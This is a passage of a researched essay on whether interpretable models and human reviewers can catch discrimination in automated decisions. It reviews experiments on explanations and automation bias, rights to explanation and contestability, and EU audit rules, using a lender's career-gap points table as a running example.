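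When the model used gender, participants who saw the bars rated it about 0.9 points less fair on a five-point scale, as premise 4 predicts. But their approval rate for women was 13 percentage points lower than that of participants without explanations, while their rate for men hardly differed. They had recognised the discrimination, yet they went along with it more than participants without explanations did, which is the opposite of what premise 5 predicts.

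When the model used the applicant's university, explanations did not make people think it less fair, and the approval rate for women was 7 points lower with them. Participants' written reasons suggest that people without explanations relied on their own impressions of a college, while those with explanations tended to adopt the model's view. One of the latter wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". A chart that shows a college counting against someone gives the reader a reason to think badly of the college. Other participants trusted the model even after learning of its bias, and one supposed that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

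Goyal and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding in rental housing markets. Explanations led people to make less fair decisions, and the effect persisted after the researchers took the model away.

Disclosure helped, but less than one might conclude from the largest figure in the table. It raised the ratio significantly only for people who were already looking at explanations of the university model. The last row shows almost no difference between people who had explanations and all the disclosures and people who had neither, so disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm the explanations had caused.

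Two features of the design limit these results. Because women in the data repaid late more often than men, participants who agreed with the model more also became slightly more accurate. The experiment therefore measures equality between the sexes, not the ability to spot wrong predictions. Everyone also learned of the bias before the second round, so the experiment had no comparison group to show how much people would have changed through practice alone.

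One finding supports human review. In every condition, the participants' decisions were more equal than the model's. People reduced the bias even without an explanation of the model, and reduced it least when they had an explanation but no warning.

### When an explanation looks suspicious

People may react to how an explanation looks, regardless of the quality of the recommendation behind it. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 people recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning a small bonus for every correct answer. A model's recommendation was wrong in six of the 14 cases, always in line with gender stereotypes. It classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

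A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research". The rest saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "she" or "husband". The researchers had trained two models, one on each kind of word, and picked biographies on which the models agreed. All participants therefore received the same recommendations, and the highlighting correctly showed which words each model had used.

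*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from one of the researchers' universities, reports that participants overrode 4.5 percentage points more recommendations when the explanations showed gendered words than when they showed job-related ones. The extra overrides fell on right and wrong recommendations alike, so the gendered words made participants more willing to override recommendations without making them better at spotting wrong ones. Accuracy was 59.5 percent without explanations, 56.9 percent with job-related words and 58.0 percent with gendered words, and the differences were not significant.

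The lower threshold still changed whom the errors affected. Without explanations, participants mistook 41 percent of the female professors for teachers, but only 22 percent of the male professors. With gendered words highlighted, they mistook fewer women and more men for teachers, which shrank the gap from about 19 points to about 10. With job-related words highlighted, the gap grew.

The gendered highlighting spread errors more evenly between men and women, but whether that was an improvement depends on what one wants from a reviewer. An auditor who compared error rates would approve, while a man who lost an opportunity because a reviewer had become suspicious of a correct recommendation would object. Schoeffer and colleagues reasonably ask researchers to distinguish fairness achieved by redistributing errors from fairness achieved by correcting them.

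The participants' sense of fairness was a poor guide to which recommendations were wrong. They rated the model with job-related words 3.5 out of 5 for fairness and the one with gendered words 2.5, although both gave the same advice. Participants who thought the model least fair overrode 52 percent of its recommendations, compared with 31 percent for those who thought it fairest, but the balance between right and wrong overrides was the same at every level of perceived fairness.

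The lender's points table would probably produce reassuring explanations. A career gap sounds relevant to whether someone will repay, just as "research" sounds relevant to whether someone is a professor. If loan officers behave like these participants, an accurate explanation that mentions only the career gap would make them less likely to question the refusals that exclude women.

### A fall in bias that chance can produce

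Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from an experiment on parole decisions in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They tested a display that explains a model's bias instead of the reasons for its decisions. A chart shows how far the model favours one ethnic group and how much each input contributes to that. This is closer to what an overseer needs to look for discrimination than a list of reasons for a single decision.

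The 48 participants, all Americans, decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers had rebalanced the profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant made decisions unaided, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and bias displays, in an order that varied from person to person. For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between decisions about Black candidates and decisions about white candidates. The average difference was 26.6 percentage points unaided, 16.7 with AI recommendations and 11.1 when the displays were added. The researchers conclude that the displays made decisions fairer.

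However, participants made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with AI and 32 with the displays. A difference between two small samples is rarely zero, even for someone with no prejudice. A person who is right 60 percent of the time might judge three out of four Black candidates correctly and two out of four white candidates, a gap of 25 percentage points. Averaging these gaps over many people doesn't cancel them out, because the average ignores their direction.

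The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If p is a person's accuracy for both groups and n is the number of candidates in each group, then the average gap that chance alone produces is approximately:

√(2/π) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The first square root, about 0.80, converts a standard deviation into an average distance from zero. The second is the standard deviation of the difference between the two accuracy rates. Participants were right about 60 percent of the time in all three conditions, so p is 0.6. For the unaided decisions, n is 4, and the formula gives 0.80 × √(0.48/4), or about 28 points.

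| | Unaided | With AI | With AI and bias display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Candidates of each race (n) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average gap in the experiment | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average gap from chance alone | 28 | 20 | 14 |

The formula is slightly inaccurate for such small numbers. An exact calculation gives 26.7, 19.2 and 13.7 points, and the first almost equals the gap in the experiment. People with no racial bias would therefore have appeared to become much fairer from one condition to the next, only because they made more decisions.

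Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment to check whether the different numbers of decisions would distort the results. They describe the variability from this source as "non-significant" but give no figures or further details, and the statement is hard to reconcile with the calculation above.

The gaps with AI are somewhat smaller than chance would produce, but this may not be a real improvement, because the recommendations were right exactly half of the time for each race. A participant who followed all of them would have been 50 percent accurate for both Black and white candidates, with no gap, whatever that participant thought of either group. Following the advice some of the time would also tend to shrink the gap.

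A random number generator produced the displays. They did not describe the system that made the recommendations, so even a participant who read them perfectly could not have used them to find its mistakes. Overall accuracy did not change, and participants agreed with the AI about as often with the displays (57 percent) as without them (59 percent). They also found the version with displays harder to use.

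None of this shows that bias displays fail. The researchers could remove the problem by comparing equal numbers of decisions from each condition, using data they already have. Until someone makes that comparison, the experiment is not evidence that premise 5 is true.

### Automation bias

Estimates of how closely people follow a biased system vary widely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time, while people without AI chose evenly across groups. The European professionals barely followed their system's recommendations. No single rate of automation bias applies to all reviewers, so an organisation that wants to know its own rate has to measure it.

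*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that explanations can make reviewers less alert. The 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The threshold c measured how much evidence people needed before they said that a theme was there. Compared with no AI, recommendations alone lowered c by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups.

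Overall accuracy did not differ significantly either, but more people saw themes that did not exist. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would have missed this change in the kind of error. If the same happened in a benefits office, officials who were shown explanations with their recommendations would need less evidence to believe that a family had committed fraud. Participants who knew more about the subject had better sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the threshold.

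*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports that people were worse at noticing a model's large errors when they could see how it worked. This counts against the European Data Protection Supervisor's claim that interpretable models naturally make oversight effective. But the finding concerns errors in general, and a reviewer who misses an absurd prediction might still notice that a scoring table deducts points for being a woman.

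A system's quality can affect human oversight as much as its clarity does. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a better one. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". The finding fits the worry that reviewers pay least attention to systems that seldom fail.

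Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters at work instead of volunteers in an experiment. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about vacancies. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of candidates from a recommendation program, which they may use or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. It compares how often suitably qualified men and women appeared on the program's lists, on the lists of recruiters who skipped the program, and on the lists of those who used it and then did their own search.

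Recruiters on their own produced more equal lists than the program did, and recruiters who used the program and then searched produced the most equal lists. These results favor human oversight, and they come from real decisions on a large scale. But the recruiters chose when to use the program, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so they may have used it for vacancies where equal lists were easier to achieve.

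The result also supports premise 5 less than it may seem to. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters' search results, so the recruiters could hardly have noticed that the program was favouring one sex in a particular list and set out to correct it. More likely, they searched differently from the program, and the imbalances in the two sets of results partly cancelled out. If so, the recruiters' involvement reduced the disparity without anyone understanding the program's choices.

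### What seems to help

Some experimental evidence supports telling reviewers specifically how a system is biased. Goyal and colleagues gave participants a figure for the bias, a rule to compare it with and a list of the colleges concerned, and those who also saw explanations then approved more women. The European professionals saw the grades for gender but received only a general warning that their system could lead them to discriminate, and they did not resist the system. A reviewer can do more with a list of women's colleges than with a warning, but the experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the detail caused the different results.

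Telling reviewers how biased a model is requires having measured the bias, and an organisation that has measured it could often change the model instead. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest disclosure for cases where the organisation cannot change the model, for example because it rents access to it.

Participants in the Commission's study also asked, in interviews and workshops, for guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends such guidance, but the experiment did not test it. Signal detection theory suggests that guidance would improve reviewers' sensitivity if it directed them to facts that separate wrong refusals from right ones. An instruction to be more critical of refusals would only move their threshold. For example, the lender could tell its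 officers to check whether an applicant with a career gap has had a secure job since, and to approve those who have, if it has evidence that such applicants repay.

Another approach is to withhold the recommendation. One group in Benk and Miller's experiment could explore the AI's evidence for and against a theme but was not told what it would conclude. Their threshold did not differ significantly from that of people without AI. They were no more accurate than the other groups. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation. Loan officers who slowed down by the same amount would need an extra hour and 18 minutes a day to review 240 files.

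The best evidence about feedback comes from a 2024 review in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 74 experimental studies of people working with AI on tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices. On average, people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same studies and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case.

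When participants had explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though this estimate rests on few results and the true figure could be zero or below. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how far to trust them. They stress that the pattern is only a correlation, since none of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants. The studies also measured performance in general, not discrimination.

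A loan officer would learn whether applicants repay only months or years later, and only for those who received loans. An officer who wrongly refuses women with career gaps would see only that most approved borrowers repay, and might conclude that the refusals were right too.

The lender can give another kind of feedback almost immediately. EU Policy Lab suggests showing reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. This could be a simple weekly note of how many women and men each officer approved and how often the officer overrode the table for each group. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test this either. An officer who saw that they had approved 48 percent of women and 72 percent of men would know that something may be wrong, but not which refusals to change.

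## Who needs to understand what, and which rules would serve them

A loan officer who learns from such a note that the approval rates are 48 and 72 percent can do little about them. The officer handles one file at a time, while the disparity comes from the points table, which takes off 40 points for a career gap of over a year. The lender's managers could change the table, and a regulator or a court might force them to. All of these people count as overseers in the argument for interpretable models, but they need different information.

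Even if all five premises were true, they would show only that interpretability helps people correct discrimination. To justify requiring interpretable models by law, one would also have to show that the requirement does more good than other rules that cost as much.

| | What they are well placed to find | What they need to know | What they need to be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | An applicant who is an exception to the model's pattern | Which facts the model used and roughly how much they counted | Look up missing facts and override the model |
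| Affected person | Wrong or missing facts about themselves | The data about them and the main reasons for the decision | Correct the data and get a new decision |
| Auditor | A difference between groups, and its cause | Each person's result, group and inputs | Run the model and follow up what happened to people |
| Regulator | An organisation that does not look for discrimination or does not correct it | Which models organisations use, what tests have found and how the organisations defend the results | Demand records and order changes |

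One body can do more than one of these jobs. The Dutch data protection authority acted as an auditor when it read the benefits office's scorecards and as a regulator when it fined the finance minister. A readable model would provide some of the knowledge in the table, but it would not grant any of the powers.

### A right to explanation

The best-known philosophical case for explanations rests on the interests of the people affected. Vredenburgh (2021) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to something if they need it to protect an important interest from a serious threat and the protection is not too burdensome. Here the interest is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability of people to present their interests and values to decision-makers and to plan their lives around the decision-makers' rules. It matters most in institutions that people cannot easily leave and where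 others have power over them, such as a tax office. Opaque decisions threaten this interest because people cannot dispute or plan around rules they do not know.

Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to two kinds of explanation. A *causal* explanation describes how the rules turn someone's details into a result, and a *normative* one explains why the result was appropriate. The lender could easily tell a refused applicant that a career gap costs 40 points and that she needed a score of 50. A normative explanation would be much harder to give, because the lender has no repayment records to justify the deduction. A duty to give normative explanations might expose this lack of evidence, but a list of reasons would not.

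This right does not require interpretable models. According to the summary in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Vredenburgh asks only for a high-level account of how inputs relate to outputs, and accepts some inaccuracy in it. Decisions that impose harms or concern entitlements call for help from a human expert and for clearer explanations than decisions that hand out benefits.

Critics doubt that a right to explanation is worth having. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, thinks the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) makes the practical objection that the right leaves the work of challenging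 bad decisions to the people they harm. Europeans already have a right to ask organisations for their personal data, but mainly journalists and insiders have used it effectively.

Ordinary people do want explanations. In group workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants expected explanations to help them find errors, expose discrimination in hiring and prepare appeals. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said. Like premise 3, this is a claim about what is necessary, and it leaves open whether the appeal will succeed.

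### What it takes to overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanations do not give people sufficient grounds to overturn a decision. They begin by defining when a decision is wrong. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the probability that someone with the details x would repay, and let τ be the probability above which the lender wants to approve people. The lender does not know p, and its records may contain mistakes, so it applies its model's estimate, p̂, to the details on file, x̃. The decision that the facts support, d, may therefore differ from the decision the lender makes, d̂:

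d = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

d̂ = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

A decision is *normatively contestable* if it does not match the true outcome (d̂ ≠ y), for example if the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. It is *epistemically contestable* if the lender has misjudged what the person's details support (d̂ ≠ d).

Suppose the lender's threshold τ is a 90 percent chance of repayment, and 85 percent of people with a certain woman's details repay. If the lender refuses her, the decision is epistemically correct, because it follows from her details and the risk the lender has chosen to accept. But if the lender refuses 100 people like her, 85 of them would have repaid, and each of those 85 refusals is normatively contestable, though nobody can tell at the time which ones they are.

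Both definitions hold decision-makers to their own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues choose these definitions partly because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender committed to its own principles should concede when a refusal conflicts with them.

Other scholars have suggested that people can find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with two years in her job because a network estimates that she has only an 80 percent chance of repaying, and an explanation shows that the estimate would fall to 78 percent if she had been there for three. If longer service never makes someone a worse risk, at least one of these estimates is wrong. But the true figure could be 79 percent in both cases, and the lender would still be right to refuse her. The conflict therefore doesn't prove that the decision was wrong.

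Counterfactuals have the same limit. If the network refuses her but approves an almost identical applicant whom the lender should treat the same way, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Common sense can also be mistaken. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment, so a lender may have good reason to give a higher earner a lower score. Most models make some errors, so finding one in a similar case is little reason to change a decision.

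They propose three other kinds of evidence. One is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender trains 20 networks on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 12 of them refuse the woman while 8 approve her. At least 8 of the networks are wrong whether or not she should get the loan, so a network picked at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her. She could reasonably ask why a random number should decide her application.

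An error in the input data can also be grounds for overturning a decision. If the lender has recorded a career gap for a woman who was working abroad, she can correct the record and ask the lender to run the model again. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data used in a decision and try a limited number of alternative inputs. This might have helped Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner who found a mistake on his COMPAS form but could not show that it had affected his score.

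The remaining kind, *overruling evidence*, is a relevant fact that the model does not use, such as a secure job since the career gap. Freiesleben and colleagues support its use with a theorem: if predictions are as good as the evidence allows, more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. This can be false when the decision threshold is not 50 percent. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 92 percent chance of repaying, and a new fact divides them into 50 with a 95 percent chance and 50 with an 89 percent chance. With a 90 percent threshold, a lender without the new fact approves everyone and is wrong about the 8 who default, on average. A lender with the fact refuses the second group, of whom 44.5 would have repaid on average, and approves the first, of whom 2.5 default, so it is wrong about 47 people.

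The lender may still be better off, because a high threshold makes sense only if a default costs much more than a lost customer. The theorem holds if we weight mistakes by these costs. But more evidence can then leave applicants as a group worse off. This is a reason to let applicants choose which extra facts to submit, as Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, instead of letting lenders collect more about everyone.

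Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside, and acknowledge that an epistemically correct decision can reflect a biased history. If lenders used to charge higher interest to women with career gaps, more of these women may have defaulted, and all 20 networks might then reject them. The paper's criticism of explanations also does not apply to direct discrimination. If changing "female" to "male" turns a refusal into an approval, a woman does not have to prove that she would have repaid. Such a comparison helped decide the Finnish credit case.

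They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence, because Article 22 lets them express their point of view and contest a decision. This goes further than the EU's highest court did in the Austrian credit case. To provide this evidence, lenders would have to train several models and answer extra submissions, and they might reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender cannot support challenges, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

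### Letting people test the model

A less demanding standard makes counterfactuals more useful. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) requires only that the affected person have information that should trigger a review, even if it would not overturn the decision. The paper discusses Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who did badly on personality tests when he applied for low-skilled service jobs. Learning that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped Behm. He would also have had to show that his illness explained the result and did not affect his work, which his earlier job reports could confirm.

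But an applicant may not receive the right counterfactual. A model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, yet accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of characteristics. For k characteristics with two values each, there are 2ᵏ − 1 alternatives to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also pick harmless ones. Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find wrong data, since a bank can show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

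Huang and Grote suggest letting affected people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the statistics. They acknowledge that someone might use many queries to reconstruct the model or infer other people's data, that better-off applicants might learn to game the system, and that case workers cost money. Their argument is philosophical and includes no data, and they leave open how serious these drawbacks can be before they become unacceptable.

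*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes a similar proposal and supports it with 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people with access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. With that access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. The four cases in which people had received detailed explanations but no other evidence all failed.

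These figures are weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had access. Stewart acknowledges that selection effects are almost certainly at work, since lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. The classification is also a problem, because in borderline cases Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about a system, which is easier for people with strong cases. Stewart also classified all the cases alone, and two tables in the paper give different numbers of failed cases without access, 10 and 12. The results fit the view that an explanation is rarely enough by itself, but four cases are too few to establish it.

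Under Stewart's proposal, a rejected person could submit up to 50 altered copies of their file to the version of the model that made the decision. If a change that should not matter reversed the result, the person would have grounds for appeal and the organisation would have to justify the difference. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. To stop organisations from making a model behave better during tests, Stewart suggests unannounced checks and penalties like those for cheating on car emissions.

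The woman with the career gap would learn less from such tests. Changing her sex would not affect her score, and the lender may already have told her what removing the gap would do. She could not learn from fifty tests of her own file that women take most of the long career gaps. The right to test a model is most useful against direct discrimination, or when a detail such as a graduation year reveals someone's age.

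Evidence also doesn't help people who have no legal claim. All six cases against online platforms in Stewart's collection failed despite full access to evidence, because Section 230, an American law, protected the companies from liability. An American woman with proof of the career-gap disparity might face a similar obstacle now that the credit regulator has removed indirect discrimination from its rules.

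### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Ben Green would put the burden on the organisation that wants to use a system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, proposals, court decisions and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. The documents seldom cite evidence that oversight works. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably detect a model's errors and that explanations do not help, and later experiments on discrimination give only limited reason for more optimism. Discretion can also introduce bias, as when American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

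Green also objects that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that if the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough instead of relying on judges to correct it.

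Oversight policies can also shift blame. Detroit police leaders chose to use a facial recognition system, and the police chief admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time. But after the system led police to arrest the wrong man, the chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

Green proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the use does not warrant an outright ban, that the decision does not depend too much on individual judgment, and that the model has passed tests of accuracy and fairness. It would also have to test the human oversight, first with members of the public, because such experiments are quick, and then with the officials who will do the work. If the tests showed that people could not perform the oversight, the agency could not rely on that oversight to justify adopting the system. The public or an elected body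 would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would track overrides to check for racial disparities.

Under this proposal, people would still need to understand the model, but mainly people other than the caseworkers. Green wants agencies to be open about the source code, training data and development process so that others can interpret the test results.

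Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, accept that human oversight is no cure for a model's flaws but still consider it crucial. They think it can make decisions fairer in three ways. People may correct a model's bias, courts can hold people but not models liable, and people can show empathy, for example when a teacher discovers that a student with poor marks is looking after younger siblings.

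These are good reasons to want a person involved, but they do not settle Green's question of whether that person can provide the oversight promised in the policy. The argument from liability can even support Green. Corrêa and colleagues themselves call the staff who do the oversight the "weakest link" and warn that the EU's AI Act may burden these staff disproportionately. The Act leaves the choice of technical oversight measures to the provider, which may not know how a particular bank works. It also does not guarantee reviewers enough time or address the risk that explanations increase trust in a faulty system.

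Corrêa and colleagues are close to Green on one practical point. They argue that the Act's freedom for deployers to organise oversight comes with an obligation, which the Act does not state explicitly, to identify and test the tasks before assigning them to staff. They are more hopeful than Green about training and better interfaces, while Green would stop an agency from using a system until its oversight had passed the test.

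### What auditors need

Even if reviewers are tested before a system is used, someone must still search for patterns across many decisions. An auditor must know which group each person belongs to to compare outcomes, and often needs to run the model on altered files to find the cause of a disparity. To judge whether the decisions were right, someone must follow up what happened to people, as the researchers did when they compared patients' risk scores with their later health.

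EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A bank that buys a scoring program can therefore use sensitive data to test the program for bias. According to the preamble, bias can also result from how deployers use a system, and it can arise in systems outside the high-risk category, such as some tools for assessing permit applications.

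Organisations may still use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to it, protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, and record why they needed it. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict limits, according to the National Law Review.

Two of the conditions could hinder good audits. Organisations must not transfer the data to other parties or give them access to it. This appears to stop a lender from giving the data to a university or campaign group that wants to check the lender's figures, and it is unclear whether a hired auditing firm counts as another party. Organisations must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. That could make it hard to check years later whether a correction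 worked.

Article 4a also states that it does not oblige deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so once the postponed rules apply, which for credit scoring is December 2027. Until then, a lender that would prefer not to know about a disparity can choose not to check for one. Comparing approval rates by ethnic origin depends on Article 4a, but comparing them by sex does not, because sex is not one of the specially protected categories.

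An audit may do little for an individual. Stewart points out that an applicant cannot overturn a refusal by citing a small overall disparity between groups. Even if a regulator makes the lender remove the line on career gaps, the women already refused still need a way to get a new decision.

### Four rules applied to the lender

Suppose again that 500 women and 500 men apply. The lender refuses 400 of them, including all 250 applicants with a career gap, 200 of whom are women. The table compares four rules that a legislature might adopt.

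| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models only | Nothing until someone reads the table, and then the 40-point deduction | Which applicants lose those points | Replacing complex models, and perhaps some accuracy |
| An explanation for each decision | Wrong data and overlooked facts in single cases | The effect on women as a group | 400 explanations, plus time to deal with challenges |
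| Mandatory outcome testing | The difference between 48 and 72 percent | Whether the rule is justified, and disparities that cancel out | Collecting and protecting personal data, and following up results |
| Proof before use that reviewers catch planted errors | Reviewers who fail to notice wrong outputs | Any kind of error that nobody thought to plant | Officers' time, and a delay before the lender can use the system |

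A rule that allows only simple models would change nothing for the lender, which already complies. If another lender replaced a neural network with a points table, an auditor's work would be easier, as it was with the readable rule in the Dutch student-grant case. But a limit on the number of inputs could lead lenders to rely on substitutes that disadvantage women.

Explanations would help some of the refused applicants. Suppose that one in ten of those with a career gap challenges the refusal, and that each challenge takes the lender an hour. The lender would spend 25 hours on the challenges and might approve a few people who have had secure jobs since their gap. It would still use the same table for the next applicants with gaps. However, on average, 20 of the 25 challenges would come from women, and a manager who kept count might begin to suspect a problem with the table.

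Outcome testing is the only one of the four rules that would reveal the disparity without anyone having to suspect career gaps or read the table. It would also cost little, because the lender already has the decisions and needs to add only each applicant's sex. Finding out whether career gaps predict default would cost much more. However, mandatory testing gives lenders an incentive to improve their figures in the easiest way. A lender could secretly give women extra points, which would be direct discrimination against men.

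To test its reviewers, the lender could mix files with deliberately wrong outputs into the officers' normal work. Suppose it expects them to catch 80 percent of these errors and wants to measure the rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. It would need about 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62 planted errors. If one file in ten had a planted error, the officers would have to review 620 files, which would take about 21 hours at two minutes each. The lender should also count how many correct outputs the officers override, because officers who overrode everything would catch every planted error.

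The choice of planted errors matters more than their number. Files with a wrong debt figure would test whether officers check facts. Outputs from an altered table that takes points off women would test whether they notice direct discrimination, and those outputs are already wrong by law. But someone must decide that refusing a woman with a career gap is wrong before the test can include that refusal as an error. Otherwise, officers could pass the test while the table still excluded everyone with a career gap.
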